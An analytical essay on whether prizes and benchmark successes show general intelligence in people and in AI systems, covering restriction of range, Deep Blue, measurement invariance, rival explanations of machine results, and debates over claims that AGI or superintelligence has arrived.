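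Reasoning ability correlated less strongly with chess skill among stronger players, at 0.14 for ranked players compared with 0.32 for unranked ones. The psychologist Anders Ericsson had predicted a pattern like this, arguing that experts gradually come to rely on learned techniques instead of general ability. If so, success at the top of a field would be poor evidence of intelligence.

Another possible explanation is restriction of range, in which a correlation shrinks because everyone in the sample is already similar in one of the two qualities. If ability and achievement correlate at 0.5 in a population, ability accounts for 25 percent of the variance in achievement (0.5²), and everything else, such as effort and luck, accounts for the other 75 percent.

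Among people with IQs above 130, scores have a standard deviation of about 5 points instead of 15, so the variance in ability is a ninth as large. Ability then contributes about 2.8 units of variance instead of 25, while everything else still contributes 75. Ability's share of the total falls from 25 percent to 3.6 percent (2.8 ÷ 77.8), and the correlation, which is the square root of that share, falls from 0.5 to about 0.19.

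Ability affects achievement as much as it did before selection, but the selected group has fewer large differences in ability. The group would still achieve more than the general population, by about 1.2 standard deviations on average. Researchers could therefore find almost no link between IQ and prizes among professional mathematicians even if becoming one took a great deal of ability.

Restriction of range also helps explain Terman's results. Nautilus reports that the IQs of his successful and unsuccessful men hardly differed, which is unsurprising because he had admitted almost nobody with an ordinary score. Stanley's study could detect differences within the top 1 percent because it used a harder test that spread out the children's scores.

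In chess, though, restriction of range seems to explain only part of the difference between ranked and unranked players. Burgoyne and colleagues note that ratings in the ranked samples had an average standard deviation of 148, compared with 200 across the whole rating system. The standard correction for this raises the ranked players' correlation from 0.14 to only about 0.19, still well below the 0.32 for unranked players. Ericsson's explanation may account for some of the remaining gap, but nobody can yet say how much, because the ranked players were mostly adults and the unranked ones mostly children, and nearly all the unranked players took a chess test instead of playing in tournaments.

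Whether someone plays chess seriously may be a better guide to their IQ than how well they play. In the five studies that reported full IQ scores, the players averaged 120.5. If the correlation between IQ and skill is 0.24, a player two standard deviations above average in skill would be expected to have an IQ only about seven points above the players' average.

### What else a prize rewards

Practice is the most obvious alternative to intelligence as an explanation of success. Burgoyne and colleagues cite earlier research in which deliberate practice accounted for a sizeable part of the differences in expert performance but left a larger part unexplained. Starting early also seems to matter. In one of the studies they cite, players who took up chess by the age of 12 had a 24 percent chance of reaching international level, compared with 2 percent for those who started later. Some of that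 gap may be due to the families and enthusiasm of children who start early.

Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, reviewed evidence on scientists, musicians, athletes and chess players, and concluded that outstanding young performers and world-class adults are largely different people. According to Fortune (2026), the analysis drew on 19 studies of about 34,000 high achievers, and at the highest adult levels, those who peaked higher had tended to perform worse when young. This doesn't contradict Stanley's results, which concern ability tests rather than early performance in a particular field. Prodigies are also so rare that they could be much more likely than other children to reach the adult elite and still make up a small minority of it. But the finding is a reason not to treat an olympiad medal at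 17 and a Fields Medal at 38 as measures of the same quality.

Motivation also matters. Cox rated 100 of her historical figures on 67 personality traits, and persistence stood out. She concluded that high intelligence with the greatest persistence leads to more eminence than the highest intelligence with somewhat less persistence.

A researcher also has to choose an important problem that somebody can solve with the methods of the day. A mathematician who spends 20 years on a problem nobody can solve yet may be as able as one who picks a problem just before the right tools arrive. Sometimes researchers find the problem by accident. Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the radiation left over from the Big Bang, which they first noticed as noise they couldn't get rid of in a radio antenna.

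Sponsorship helps people get into a position to win. The sociologist Harriet Zuckerman found that more than half of the American science laureates she studied had worked under an older laureate earlier in their careers. The younger scientists may have learned to recognize a good problem, or benefited from the older scientist's reputation. But laureates may also attract the most able students, so this finding doesn't separate the effect of sponsorship from that of ability.

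In 1968 another sociologist, Robert Merton, described the Matthew effect, which he named after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew that says those who have will be given more. He argued that famous scientists get more credit than unknown ones for similar work, for instance when they publish together or make the same discovery independently. Recognition then brings money, equipment and good students, which make the next discovery more likely. Two equally able scientists can end up with very different records because one had an early success. A scientist's fifth award also adds much less evidence of ability than the first, because the earlier four helped the scientist win it.

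Prize rules also limit who can win. The Fields Medal goes only to mathematicians who are under 40 at the start of the award year. Andrew Wiles completed his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem at 41 and never received one. No more than three people can share a Nobel Prize. Three physicists received the 2017 physics prize for detecting gravitational waves, although the paper that announced the detection had more than 1,000 authors. The three winners were not necessarily more intelligent than the other authors.

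These influences weaken the evidence about ability from losing a prize more than the evidence from winning one. A winner still had to do the work, but many people of equal ability miss out because of age, luck or an unfashionable subject.

### What the observer already knows

The evidence from people suggests that someone who wins a major prize in science or mathematics is probably well above average on the abilities that intelligence tests measure, though perhaps no higher than many colleagues who have won nothing.

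That claim is about differences between people, but the argument about machines uses "general intelligence" to mean a capacity that nearly every adult has. A prize therefore adds almost nothing to our confidence that a particular adult has it. Suppose we are 99 percent sure before hearing about the prize, and a person with this capacity is ten times as likely to win as a person without it. The odds rise from 99:1 to 990:1, and our confidence from 99 percent to 99.9 percent.

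Anyone who meets a Nobel laureate in chemistry will assume that she can follow a conversation, learn a card game, plan a journey and cope when the train is cancelled. These assumptions are safe, but they come from general knowledge of people, since the Nobel committee tested none of these abilities.

A chemistry prize is good evidence that the winner can also talk, find their way around and deal with strangers, because in people these abilities come together. Children learn these skills years before they learn any chemistry, and they go on using them to get through school and run a laboratory. The positive manifold, the tendency of people who do well on one cognitive test to do well on others, gives some further support. The link is a fact about how people develop, not a logical necessity, and nobody assumed that a chess machine had the same range of abilities.

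Even in people, the assumptions have limits, because a prize doesn't guarantee good judgement outside the winner's field. *Nobelists Gone Wild* (2021) collects cases of brilliant scientists with strange beliefs, starting with Isaac Newton, who put much of his energy into alchemy and tried to calculate the year God created the universe. Newton is a slightly unfair example, since alchemy was more respectable in his day, and a list of cases can't show whether such beliefs are more common among great scientists than among other people.

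The observer can more safely expect ordinary competence from the laureate, but this expectation comes from knowledge of people rather than from the prize. The observer would also expect the laureate's neighbour, who has never won anything, to manage the card game and the cancelled train. If the laureate later developed severe dementia, the observer would stop expecting these things of her, although she would still have the prize.

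## Whether the inference from prize to intelligence carries over to machines

A human laureate's acquaintances can draw on long experience of people, but those who meet a prizewinning machine have no comparable experience of machines. Premise (3) of the argument from prize to intelligence, that what a result shows about a person it also shows about a machine, therefore needs separate evidence. Some of that evidence is nearly 30 years old, because researchers once expected from chess what many people now expect from mathematics.

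### The chess precedent

In 1958 the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual activity. This was reasonable at the time, since every strong player anyone had met could also hold a conversation and learn a trade. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter went further in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, guessing that a program able to beat everyone at chess would need general intelligence, and that it might then find chess boring and ask to talk about poetry. Davis quotes this prediction in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* and recalls that it seemed far-fetched to him even in 1979.

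IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997. In *Deep Blue*, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) describe how their machine chose a move. It searched through possible sequences of moves and replies, looking about 12 turns ahead along every line of play and further along the critical ones. It scored the resulting positions on some 8,000 features, such as the safety of the king, and picked the move that led to the best position it could force. During the match it examined an average of 126 million positions a second on 480 purpose-built chips. The designers had fixed the list of features in the hardware, and had added some to correct weaknesses that Kasparov exposed when he beat an earlier version in 1996.

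Deep Blue's team received the Fredkin Prize for the 1997 victory, so a machine had already earned its makers an expert prize. But the machine could only play chess. Davis, writing after the 1996 match, points out that it couldn't answer questions such as what checkmate is or whether a bishop on a black square can ever reach a white one. IBM's *Deep Blue* reports that the machine's architecture was later used in finance, data mining and drug development. Engineers had to adapt it for those uses, and playing chess did not make the machine better at anything else.

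Deep Blue's builders made a champion chess machine without first finding out how people think, which Newell, Shaw and Simon had assumed was impossible. The historian Thomas Haigh, quoted in Live Science's *What Is Intelligence?*, calls Deep Blue a departure from the older ambition of building a general-purpose reasoner.

The match showed that a narrow system can play chess at the highest level. It also showed that a win can be much stronger evidence of general intelligence in a person than in a machine. A person without general intelligence almost never wins an expert prize, so nearly every human winner has it. A chess machine with general intelligence would have been about as likely to win as one without it (a likelihood ratio close to 1), because searching a tree of moves works whether or not the machine can do anything else.

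Chess was especially open to this treatment because it is a well-structured problem, with fixed moves, no hidden information and a definite test for winning, as Roitblat (2025) explains in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*. Once somebody has described the game as a tree, the machine only has to search its branches. Mathematics written in Lean has some of the same structure, since Lean fixes the legal steps and checks whether the proof is finished. Narrow machines have had some success there too. Google DeepMind built AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 specifically for mathematics, and neither can hold a conversation. Together they earned a silver-medal score, close to gold, at the 2024 IMO, after people translated the problems into formal language for them.

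But none of this shows that the machines of 2026 are narrow. The fact that a calculator can do nothing but multiply doesn't mean that an accountant who multiplies is equally limited. Today's language models can answer both of Davis's questions about chess and then talk about poetry. In 2023, Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* contrasted older systems that concentrated on one task with language models, which it described as already general.

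### The case from accumulated evidence

That breadth is the basis of the argument that Chen and colleagues published in February 2026. It has four steps:

(a) People judge one another's general intelligence from behaviour, without looking inside anyone's head.

(b) The same standard should apply to machines.

(c) By that standard, the leading language models do at least as well as many people.

(d) General intelligence is the best explanation of how well they do.

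Therefore the leading language models have general intelligence.

Johnson sets out three tiers of evidence for (c) in an article for the authors' university. The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a study from March 2025, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time, more often than they chose the actual humans. The expert tier requires gold-medal performance at an olympiad, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues held that the models had reached the first two tiers, and considered the third irrelevant because hardly any people reach it.

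In people, meeting a higher tier implies meeting the lower ones, since anyone who wins an olympiad medal can also hold a conversation. Machines can meet a higher tier without the lower ones, as AlphaProof did. The argument therefore works only if a single system meets the whole of the first two tiers, and the olympiad medal is then one item on a long list, which could be removed with very little loss to the argument. The Riemann and Navier-Stokes proofs also add less to this argument than their fame suggests, because they add depth in a field where the models were already strong.

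Step (d) is an inference to the best explanation, in which one accepts the hypothesis that would best account for the evidence. Roitblat objects to such inferences on the logical ground that success doesn't prove general intelligence, even though general intelligence would lead to success, just as we can't tell from missing cookies who took them. He is right that the inference isn't deductively valid, but neither is a doctor's diagnosis. Such an inference can still be well supported, as when crumbs on one child's shirt are pretty good evidence that the child took the cookies.

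The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a better objection to (a) and (b) in a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. When we judge another person by their behaviour, we also know that they have a human brain and, usually, that they aren't reading the answers off a phone. A best explanation has to take account of everything we know, including where the behaviour came from. He compares this to shopping for fruit, where a glance is normally enough, but not for someone who knows that many people have been making convincing imitations.

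This seems right. The same standard of reasoning should apply to people and machines, but applying it to different background information can give different verdicts, as it did with Kasparov and Deep Blue, so asking more questions about the machine isn't prejudice.

It is less clear that the extra information counts against language models. Maudlin relies on an old thought experiment about a giant table that lists a sensible reply to every possible message. The table would converse perfectly but have no intelligence, so good conversation doesn't logically guarantee intelligence. He adds that the table's size doesn't matter, which is true for the logical point. But an inference to the best explanation only requires an explanation better than the others that might actually be true. The table isn't a realistic alternative, because 30 characters allow about 10^1,477 possible messages of 1,000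 characters, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. The table also couldn't contain a proof of the Riemann hypothesis unless whoever filled it in had already found one.

In *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) offers a rival explanation whose mechanism certainly exists. He argues that we don't fully understand how human minds produce behaviour, but we know that language models work by statistically optimised prediction of the next token. He thinks this mechanism is enough to explain what they do, which leaves nothing for intelligence to explain.

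This conclusion is premature, because knowing that developers trained a model to predict text doesn't tell us how it finds a proof, just as knowing that evolution selected brains for reproduction doesn't tell us how Perelman found his. Leon Bergen, one of Chen's co-authors, says in Johnson that researchers have built very capable systems without understanding why they succeeded. Vannacci would also accept a machine as intelligent only if its known mechanism could not fully account for its behaviour. By that standard, people would no longer count as intelligent if neuroscientists ever explained the brain completely.

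### Whether sceptics keep moving the test

Chen and colleagues also accuse sceptics of shifting their position after each new success. Gilestro develops this charge at length in *The Mimicry Trap*. The trap is to accept that a machine did something impressive and then call it imitation, so that no achievement could ever count as evidence of intelligence. He finds the same habit in the study of animals. In one experiment, bumblebees watched another bee roll a ball to a target for a reward. When tested alone, they rolled whichever ball was closest rather than the more distant one they had seen moved. A bee that was only copying should have used the same ball.

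Gilestro wants sceptics to say in advance what result would change their minds. The test must be one that somebody could run, and its result must also count as evidence of intelligence in a person or an animal. This is a fair demand, and Vannacci's standard doesn't meet it, because no computer program could satisfy that standard whatever it did. Chollet's games come much closer, because he published the test and the human scores before machines did well on it.

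Still, dropping a test after a machine passes it is sometimes justified. People who stopped treating chess as a sign of general intelligence after 1997 were learning from the evidence, because Deep Blue's builders could explain exactly how it won without general intelligence. According to Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, Hofstadter later remarked that we learned nothing about how people play chess from the machine's excellent play. The remark was a little convenient for him, since his own prediction had failed, but it is true. Dropping a test is suspicious when nobody has learned how the machine passed and the only reason for dropping it is that a machine did.

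Chen and colleagues also need to answer Gilestro's question. They do not disqualify language models for making things up, having no body, lacking goals of their own or needing far more data than a child. On learning, they reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays just as well as one who took a year. That is true of skill, but it would not satisfy Chollet, who equates intelligence with learning efficiency. Each of these allowances has some merit, but together they make it hard to see what failure would count against the theory. The best clue is their remark that a pocket calculator lacks general intelligence despite its superhuman arithmetic, so presumably a model that won prizes in mathematics but failed at everything else would lack it too.

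### Like outputs from unlike processes

*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* is Marcus's longer version of a reply to Chen and colleagues that he published in Nature with Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro. Its central premise is that very different processes can produce similar behaviour. In 1964 the psychologists Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland reported training pigeons to distinguish photographs with people in them from photographs without. The pigeons could then sort pictures they had never seen. Marcus and his co-authors point out that this doesn't show that pigeons can reason flexibly beyond the task.

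The premise is true, and Deep Blue illustrates it at least as well as the pigeons do, but it supports a narrower conclusion than they want. The pigeons only sorted photographs. If a pigeon could also write captions for the photographs, translate them into French and correct its own mistakes, we would still want to know how it did so, but we would no longer think of it as just a bird that sorts photographs. The example is therefore a good reply to anyone who infers general intelligence from a single prize, but a weak reply to Chen and colleagues, whose evidence is the range of things one model can do.

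A process that differs from the human one may also still be intelligent. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the Nature argument to functionalism, roughly the view that what matters about a mind is what it does, not what it is made of. One can reject functionalism about consciousness or feeling and still accept it about problem solving. Even Roitblat, who is as sceptical as Marcus, accepts that a general intelligence need not solve problems as people do. A difference in process matters only if it leads to failures that the original test didn't reveal.

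The reply gives a very good example from a 2025 study in which language models and people judged how reliable various news sources were. Their final verdicts often agreed. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, whereas the models gave confident answers. Comparing only the verdicts would have hidden this difference. Marcus and his co-authors conclude that we can learn nothing about the underlying process from similar behaviour alone. But the researchers found the difference by looking at more of the behaviour, which suggests the milder conclusion that we should do the same.

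Later results have made some of the reply's other examples outdated. It plays down the early proofs of Erdős's conjectures, partly on the grounds that some problems on his list are open only because few people have worked on them. That objection doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis, which many mathematicians have tried to prove. The reply also says that language models struggle with long tasks, which is hard to reconcile with Claude's 11 days of work on Fermat's Last Theorem.

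The objection that models depend on people to choose and organise their work has held up better. People steered both the Riemann and Navier-Stokes projects, although Claude's August result on the zeros needed much less direction. The claim that models only recombine known techniques is hard to test, because the same description fits much good human mathematics.

Marcus and his co-authors also cite economic evidence, such as Daron Acemoglu's estimate that automation by AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. Productivity gains are a poor guide to intelligence because they depend on which tasks firms hand over and how quickly, and a firm can be slow to make use of a brilliant employee too.

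Finally, they say that Chen and colleagues have weakened the standard for AGI, because the term originally meant robust competence in new situations. This is partly a dispute about a word, but the older meaning is the one that matters for premise (3), because people who are impressed by a prize usually expect the winner to cope with something new.

### Measurement invariance

Suppose that a model really is broadly capable. It would still be a further step to say how capable by reading its score on a test for people. That step requires measurement invariance between people and machines. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, give a formal definition that goes back to William Meredith in 1993:

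F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X is the score, ξ is the quality the test should measure, y is any level of that quality, g is the test-taker's group, and F is the distribution of scores. If the equation holds, once we know how much of the quality a test-taker has, learning their group doesn't change what score we expect.

An English vocabulary test fails this condition for a child who grew up speaking Spanish, because that child will score lower than an equally intelligent child from an English-speaking home. With machines, a test could easily overstate intelligence instead. Roitblat cites a College Board figure that 20 hours of practice raises SAT scores by 115 points, and a language model's training can include far more practice material than anyone could get through in 20 hours.

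A simple model shows how misleading this can be. Sühr and colleagues write the score on question i as

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢ × ξ + εᵢ

where αᵢ is the score to expect when ξ is zero, λᵢ is the loading, as in Spearman's equation, and εᵢ is random error. Suppose, with invented figures and for a whole test, that people's scores average 50 + 10ξ, where ξ counts standard deviations above the human mean. Suppose that models, having practised on thousands of similar tests, average 80 + 2ξ. A score of 80 then indicates a person three standard deviations above the mean, but a machine of exactly average ability. The two answer sheets could be identical.

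Sühr and colleagues describe a real case from personality testing. Questionnaires often ask about the same trait in opposite ways, so that agreeing with "I am talkative" raises the score for extraversion and agreeing with "I am quiet" lowers it. On a five-point scale, a model that answers 4 to both gets 4 points for the first and 2 for the second, an average of 3. Human averages for the main traits in one large sample ran from 2.89 to 3.66, so a model that agrees with everything can score like an ordinary person.

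Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models human tests of sexism, racism and morality, and compared the scores with the models' behaviour in realistic tasks. The scores did not match the behaviour, and some correlated with it negatively. This evidence applies only loosely to prizes, because a model can describe itself as fair-minded without being so, but has to solve problems to do well in a mathematics olympiad.

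Invariance can fail between models too. MMLU, a widely used benchmark, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Training a model on legal questions would therefore raise its overall score much more than training it on chemistry. Sühr and colleagues find it absurd to say that the legal training had made the model more generally intelligent.

Researchers usually check for invariance by estimating the α's and λ's separately in each group and seeing whether they agree. This requires a sample of test-takers from each group. It isn't obvious what a representative sample of machines would be. One public leaderboard lists some 4,500 models, but many are variants of a few originals. Prizes make the problem worse because they produce few scores. With an olympiad, one can at most check whether the same problems are hard for machines and students. In 2025 the OpenAI and Google DeepMind systems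 both failed on the sixth problem, which was also the hardest for the students. That is what we would expect if invariance held, but it is only one problem.

The recommendation in Sühr and colleagues' title goes too far if it means that we learn nothing from giving human tests to machines. A proof is correct whoever wrote it, so it can show that a system can prove theorems even without invariance. We need invariance to infer from the proof where the system falls on a human scale of intelligence. Claims that a model has an IQ of 150, or is as intelligent as a gold medallist, therefore depend entirely on invariance. Chen and colleagues' argument depends on it much less, because they mostly count the kinds of task a model can do.

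Counting the tasks a model does well may also fail to measure general intelligence. Sühr and colleagues imagine a benchmark called IntelliBench, whose makers say it measures general intelligence because models that do well on other benchmarks also do well on it. This correlation might only reflect how much computing power was used to train each model. More computing power could improve a model's performance on every familiar test without making it any better at unfamiliar ones.

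Some test makers already avoid treating a high score as evidence of general intelligence. The creators of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions, wrote that a high score would show expert-level performance but "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities or artificial general intelligence" (quoted in University of Sydney, 2026). CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) reports on a Science article whose authors want researchers to stop asking whether an AI system can match or replace a person.

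### Four explanations of a winning result

Psychologists who study animals and babies have long had to avoid assuming that a test means the same thing for their subjects as it would for an adult. Melanie Mitchell argues in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* that AI researchers should copy these psychologists' methods. Her main example is Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. In 1904 official investigators declared his abilities genuine. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then found that Hans failed whenever the questioner didn't know the answer or stood where Hans couldn't see their face. The horse had been reading people's expressions to tell when to stop tapping.

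Pfungst succeeded because he had a definite rival explanation and looked for a case in which it predicted something different. For a machine that has produced a prize-level result, there are at least four explanations to compare:

- recall, meaning that the system reproduced an answer, or a close variant of one, from its training data;
- narrow training, which gave it real skill at this kind of problem and little else;
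- large-scale search, in which it made so many attempts that one was likely to succeed;
- general ability, which would also serve it well on unfamiliar tasks of other kinds.

| Explanations to tell apart | An observation that would do it |
|---|---|
| Recall or narrow training | On a new problem of a familiar kind, with no published answer, recall fails and narrow training succeeds. |
| Recall or large-scale search | On a new problem with an automatic checker, extra attempts help a system that searches but not one that relies on recall. |
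| Recall or general ability | If someone alters a well-known problem so that the usual answer is wrong, a system that relies on recall still gives the usual answer. |
| Narrow training or large-scale search | With only one attempt at each problem, a well-trained system still solves many familiar problems, while a system that relies on search solves very few. |
| Narrow training or general ability | A narrowly trained system fails at unfamiliar tasks of other kinds unless it gets more training. |
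| Large-scale search or general ability | As a problem gets bigger, the cost of searching rises steeply, but a general argument costs little more. |

Mitchell and Martha Lewis tested older GPT models on altered puzzles. A standard puzzle says that abc changes to abd and asks for the matching change to pqrs. They put the same puzzle in an invented alphabet, with some letters reordered or with symbols instead of letters. People did about as well as before, but the models did much worse, which suggests the models had relied heavily on the familiar alphabet.

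A correct answer can also come from an unintended method. Mitchell's group gave OpenAI's o3 and two other models simplified puzzles in the style of ARC and asked them to state the rule behind each puzzle as well as produce the grid. When the models' grids were right, their stated rule was the intended one about 70 percent of the time, compared with about 90 percent for people. These models are now well behind the best, so their figure is out of date, but asking for the rule is still a good way to check how a model reached its answer.

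A puzzle that Roitblat discusses illustrates the last row of the table. It asks whether 31 dominoes, each the size of two squares, can cover the 62 squares left when two opposite corners are cut off a chessboard. A computer could try every arrangement, but would have to start again for a larger board. Opposite corners have the same colour, so the cut board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Every domino covers one square of each colour, so the dominoes cannot cover the board. The same argument works for any chessboard with an even number of squares along each side. Roitblat wrote in 2025 that models could repeat insights like this from their training data but could not solve such problems when no answer was known. The proofs of 2026 have made the second claim out of date.

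Those proofs also rule out recall of a published answer. An open problem is a natural version of Pfungst's control, because nobody who put the question to the machine knew the answer. However, a helper such as Alpöge can still contribute without knowing the answer.

Search explains more, particularly for Navier-Stokes, where OpenAI ran 10,000 agents, but it can't be the whole explanation even there. Deep Blue examined about 23 billion positions for a three-minute move. Claude's August result on the zeros took 31 million tokens, fewer than the positions Deep Blue examined in a quarter of a second. The comparison is rough because tokens and chess positions are different units. But 20 words from a vocabulary of 1,000 can form 10^60 different sequences, and a blind search would never have reached a proof of any length, so something was directing Claude to promising ideas.

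That leaves narrow training and general ability, and the proofs don't show which of the two directed the work. The fact that the winning models are general-purpose doesn't settle the matter either. A company could train one model separately for mathematics, programming, law and a hundred other subjects, and the result would look general on every familiar test but be closer to a hundred narrow systems combined. The ARC-AGI-3 games are evidence against this description of the best models, though weaker evidence if developers trained them on similar games.

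A developer could test more directly whether a model's mathematical skill carries over to other tasks. It could train two copies of a model identically, except that only one received intensive training in mathematics, and then give both unfamiliar tasks that involve no mathematics. If the mathematically trained copy did clearly better, a prize in mathematics would be evidence of broader ability. The skill that wins the prizes would be largely separate from the abilities the model uses on other tasks if that copy did no better.

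## Whether success at the hardest tasks predicts success elsewhere

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has an argument that, if sound, would make such an experiment unnecessary. On November 22, 2026, two days after the Riemann proof came out, he argued on X that a machine that has solved a problem harder than anything in other fields must already be intelligent enough for those fields.

### The argument from difficulty

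Wang starts with AIME, the American school mathematics contest, which OpenAI's o3 model began to ace in December 2024. According to BusinessToday's *'Superintelligence is...'*, he considers AIME's hardest problems more intellectually difficult than day-to-day work in engineering, coding, cybersecurity or business. Researchers then spent two years adding what the models lacked for that work, such as specialised knowledge and the ability to act as agents. Hindustan Times quotes Wang's conclusion that "lack of raw intelligence was not the bottleneck".

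He thinks the Riemann hypothesis has now moved the line much higher. He considers it harder than the hardest problems in nearly every major academic field, and concludes that only "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation" still keep AI from outdoing the best people everywhere. By plumbing he presumably means the software that connects a model to tools and data. He also considers AI research easier than the Riemann hypothesis, and infers that models will be able to automate all of it.

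Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* that the post had more than 8 million views in half a day and alarmed both a former speechwriter for President Obama and the conservative commentator Megyn Kelly. Both feared losing control of the machines, but neither questioned the premise about intelligence, which is much less secure than the reaction suggests.

The argument holds only if tasks fall on a single scale of difficulty, so that anyone who can do the hardest task can also do all the easier ones. Some abilities work like this, since a person who can lift 100 kilograms can lift 50. But a great mathematician who speaks no Korean can't order lunch in Korean, even though proving a theorem is harder.

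Wang could correctly answer that knowing Korean is know-how, but he could explain a machine's failure in any field by saying that it had enough intelligence and lacked only know-how. No failure would then count against his view. On Chollet's conception, intelligence is efficiency in acquiring know-how, so Wang is treating the thing in dispute as a remaining obstacle.

The best evidence for his argument is that success at coding followed success at mathematics in the two years after 2024. However, developers spent those years training models to code, so this may show only that they can train a model to do one hard thing and then another. The models that learned to code well were also newer than o3, so we can't tell whether o3 was already intelligent enough for the work or whether its successors became more intelligent.

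Wang adds that many physicists would call the atomic bomb a homework problem compared with the Riemann hypothesis, but this comparison weakens his case. The wartime project employed more than 100,000 people, most of them on construction and industrial work such as separating uranium. If the physics was the easy part, then know-how, plumbing and experimentation can be nearly all of a great achievement, and a machine that lacks them may be far from such an achievement.

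A better version of the argument relies on invention instead of difficulty. Understanding AI quotes Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, as saying in March 2026 that a proof of the hypothesis would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. The ability to invent methods would be useful in every field. But the proof is so long and rough that mathematicians can't yet say how much of it is new, and a mathematician chose its direction.

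Marcus (2026) makes this human help the main point of *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*. He infers that AGI has not arrived, because an AGI would not have needed the mathematician. That inference is too quick, because almost any human mathematician would also have needed help, and they all have general intelligence.

As thezvi points out in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, people had named this problem in advance as a warning sign, so nobody chose it after seeing what machines could do. This answers another familiar objection, that when AI solves a famous problem, it may have solved one that happened to be easy for machines.

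### Driving, robots and cats

Elon Musk went further than Wang on the same day. Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’* reports that he wrote "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived" and welcomed readers to the singularity. Superintelligence is AI far beyond the best human minds, and the singularity is a hypothetical period in which such AI greatly speeds up technological change. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that he didn't name the model he meant or give specific evidence.

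Yann LeCun replied a few hours later, writing sarcastically that we have superintelligence but still don't have level-5 driving, meaning a car that can drive itself in all conditions. He wrote that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours of practice, while developers have billions of hours of data. He added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training, and implied that robots fall short of cats too.

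NDTV (2026) reports several replies from other users, including one that the 17-year-old has really had 17 years of training. This is fair, for the reason discussed with Chollet's formula, and it also applies to the eight-year-old. But the teenager spent almost none of those years driving, and people expect a general intelligence to be able to turn general experience into a new skill within 20 hours.

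Another user said that superhuman self-driving cars already carry customers, so it doesn't matter what we call level 5. Level 5 is an extreme standard, since many good human drivers would refuse to cross a mountain pass in a blizzard. But the driverless taxis and the model that helped prove the Riemann hypothesis are separate systems, and two excellent narrow systems don't add up to one general system. LeCun's complaint has the same fault in reverse, because the shortcomings of driving systems are poor evidence about what Claude could learn.

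A third user told LeCun that he sounded like people in 2024 who mocked ChatGPT for miscounting the letter R in "strawberry". That comparison is a good reason not to assume that today's failures will last. But Musk had said that superintelligence had already arrived, so failures in 2026 count against his claim even if they end by 2028.

LeCun was answering Musk, but his point about data is a stronger objection to Wang. If machines now lack only know-how, driving should be one of the easier fields for them to master, since developers have had billions of hours of recordings to teach them with. Wang could reply that the remaining problems concern safety and rare events, or that driving isn't an academic field. The second reply would narrow his claim considerably, because he also wrote about AI outdoing people everywhere.

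### Moravec's paradox

The pattern LeCun described is known in robotics as Moravec's paradox. Tasks that people find hard are often easy for machines, and vice versa. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon University observed that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving around.

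His explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been seeing, moving and grasping for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection has had plenty of time to build these skills into their brains. Abstract reasoning is much more recent, so people do it slowly and with effort. Seeing feels easy only because we don't notice how much work the brain is doing.

If Moravec was right, our sense of difficulty measures how poorly evolution prepared us for a task, not how much computation the task takes. Most people struggle to multiply two ten-digit numbers, but a pocket calculator does it at once. Recognising a friend from behind in a crowd takes people no effort, but computers couldn't do it for decades. Wang ranks tasks by human effort. Resolving the Riemann hypothesis may well be at the top of that ranking, but a machine could do it without being able to do every task ranked below it.

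The paradox describes a pattern in the machines of the 1980s, and it doesn't always hold. Conversation is also effortless for people, yet language models became good at it before they were good at olympiad problems. One likely reason is that people have written down a vast amount of language, but nobody records the forces in their fingers when they tie a shoelace. On this view, the gap comes from missing data, and better data could close it. Driving is hard to explain this way because so much driving data already exists.

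### Why automatic checking matters

AI may have advanced so quickly in mathematics because a computer can check the answers, regardless of how hard the problems are for people. In a post that thezvi quotes, Yudkowsky predicts that the methods behind the Riemann proof will make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test".

Reinforcement learning requires a way to tell which attempts succeeded. In Lean, a checker accepts or rejects each attempted proof, regardless of how confidently it is written, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the accepted ones. If each check takes a second, one computer can grade about 86,000 attempts a day.

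Good feedback is much harder to get in other fields. Testing a treatment for a disease that develops over ten years requires patients and a long wait, and the result may still be unclear. Short stories are quick to read, but readers disagree about them, and a model trained on readers' votes learns to win votes, which isn't quite the same as writing well. Driving is somewhere in between. A crash is clearly a failure, but fatal crashes in the United States happen only about once every 100 million miles, so developers need huge distances or a very good simulator to learn whether a change has made a car safer.

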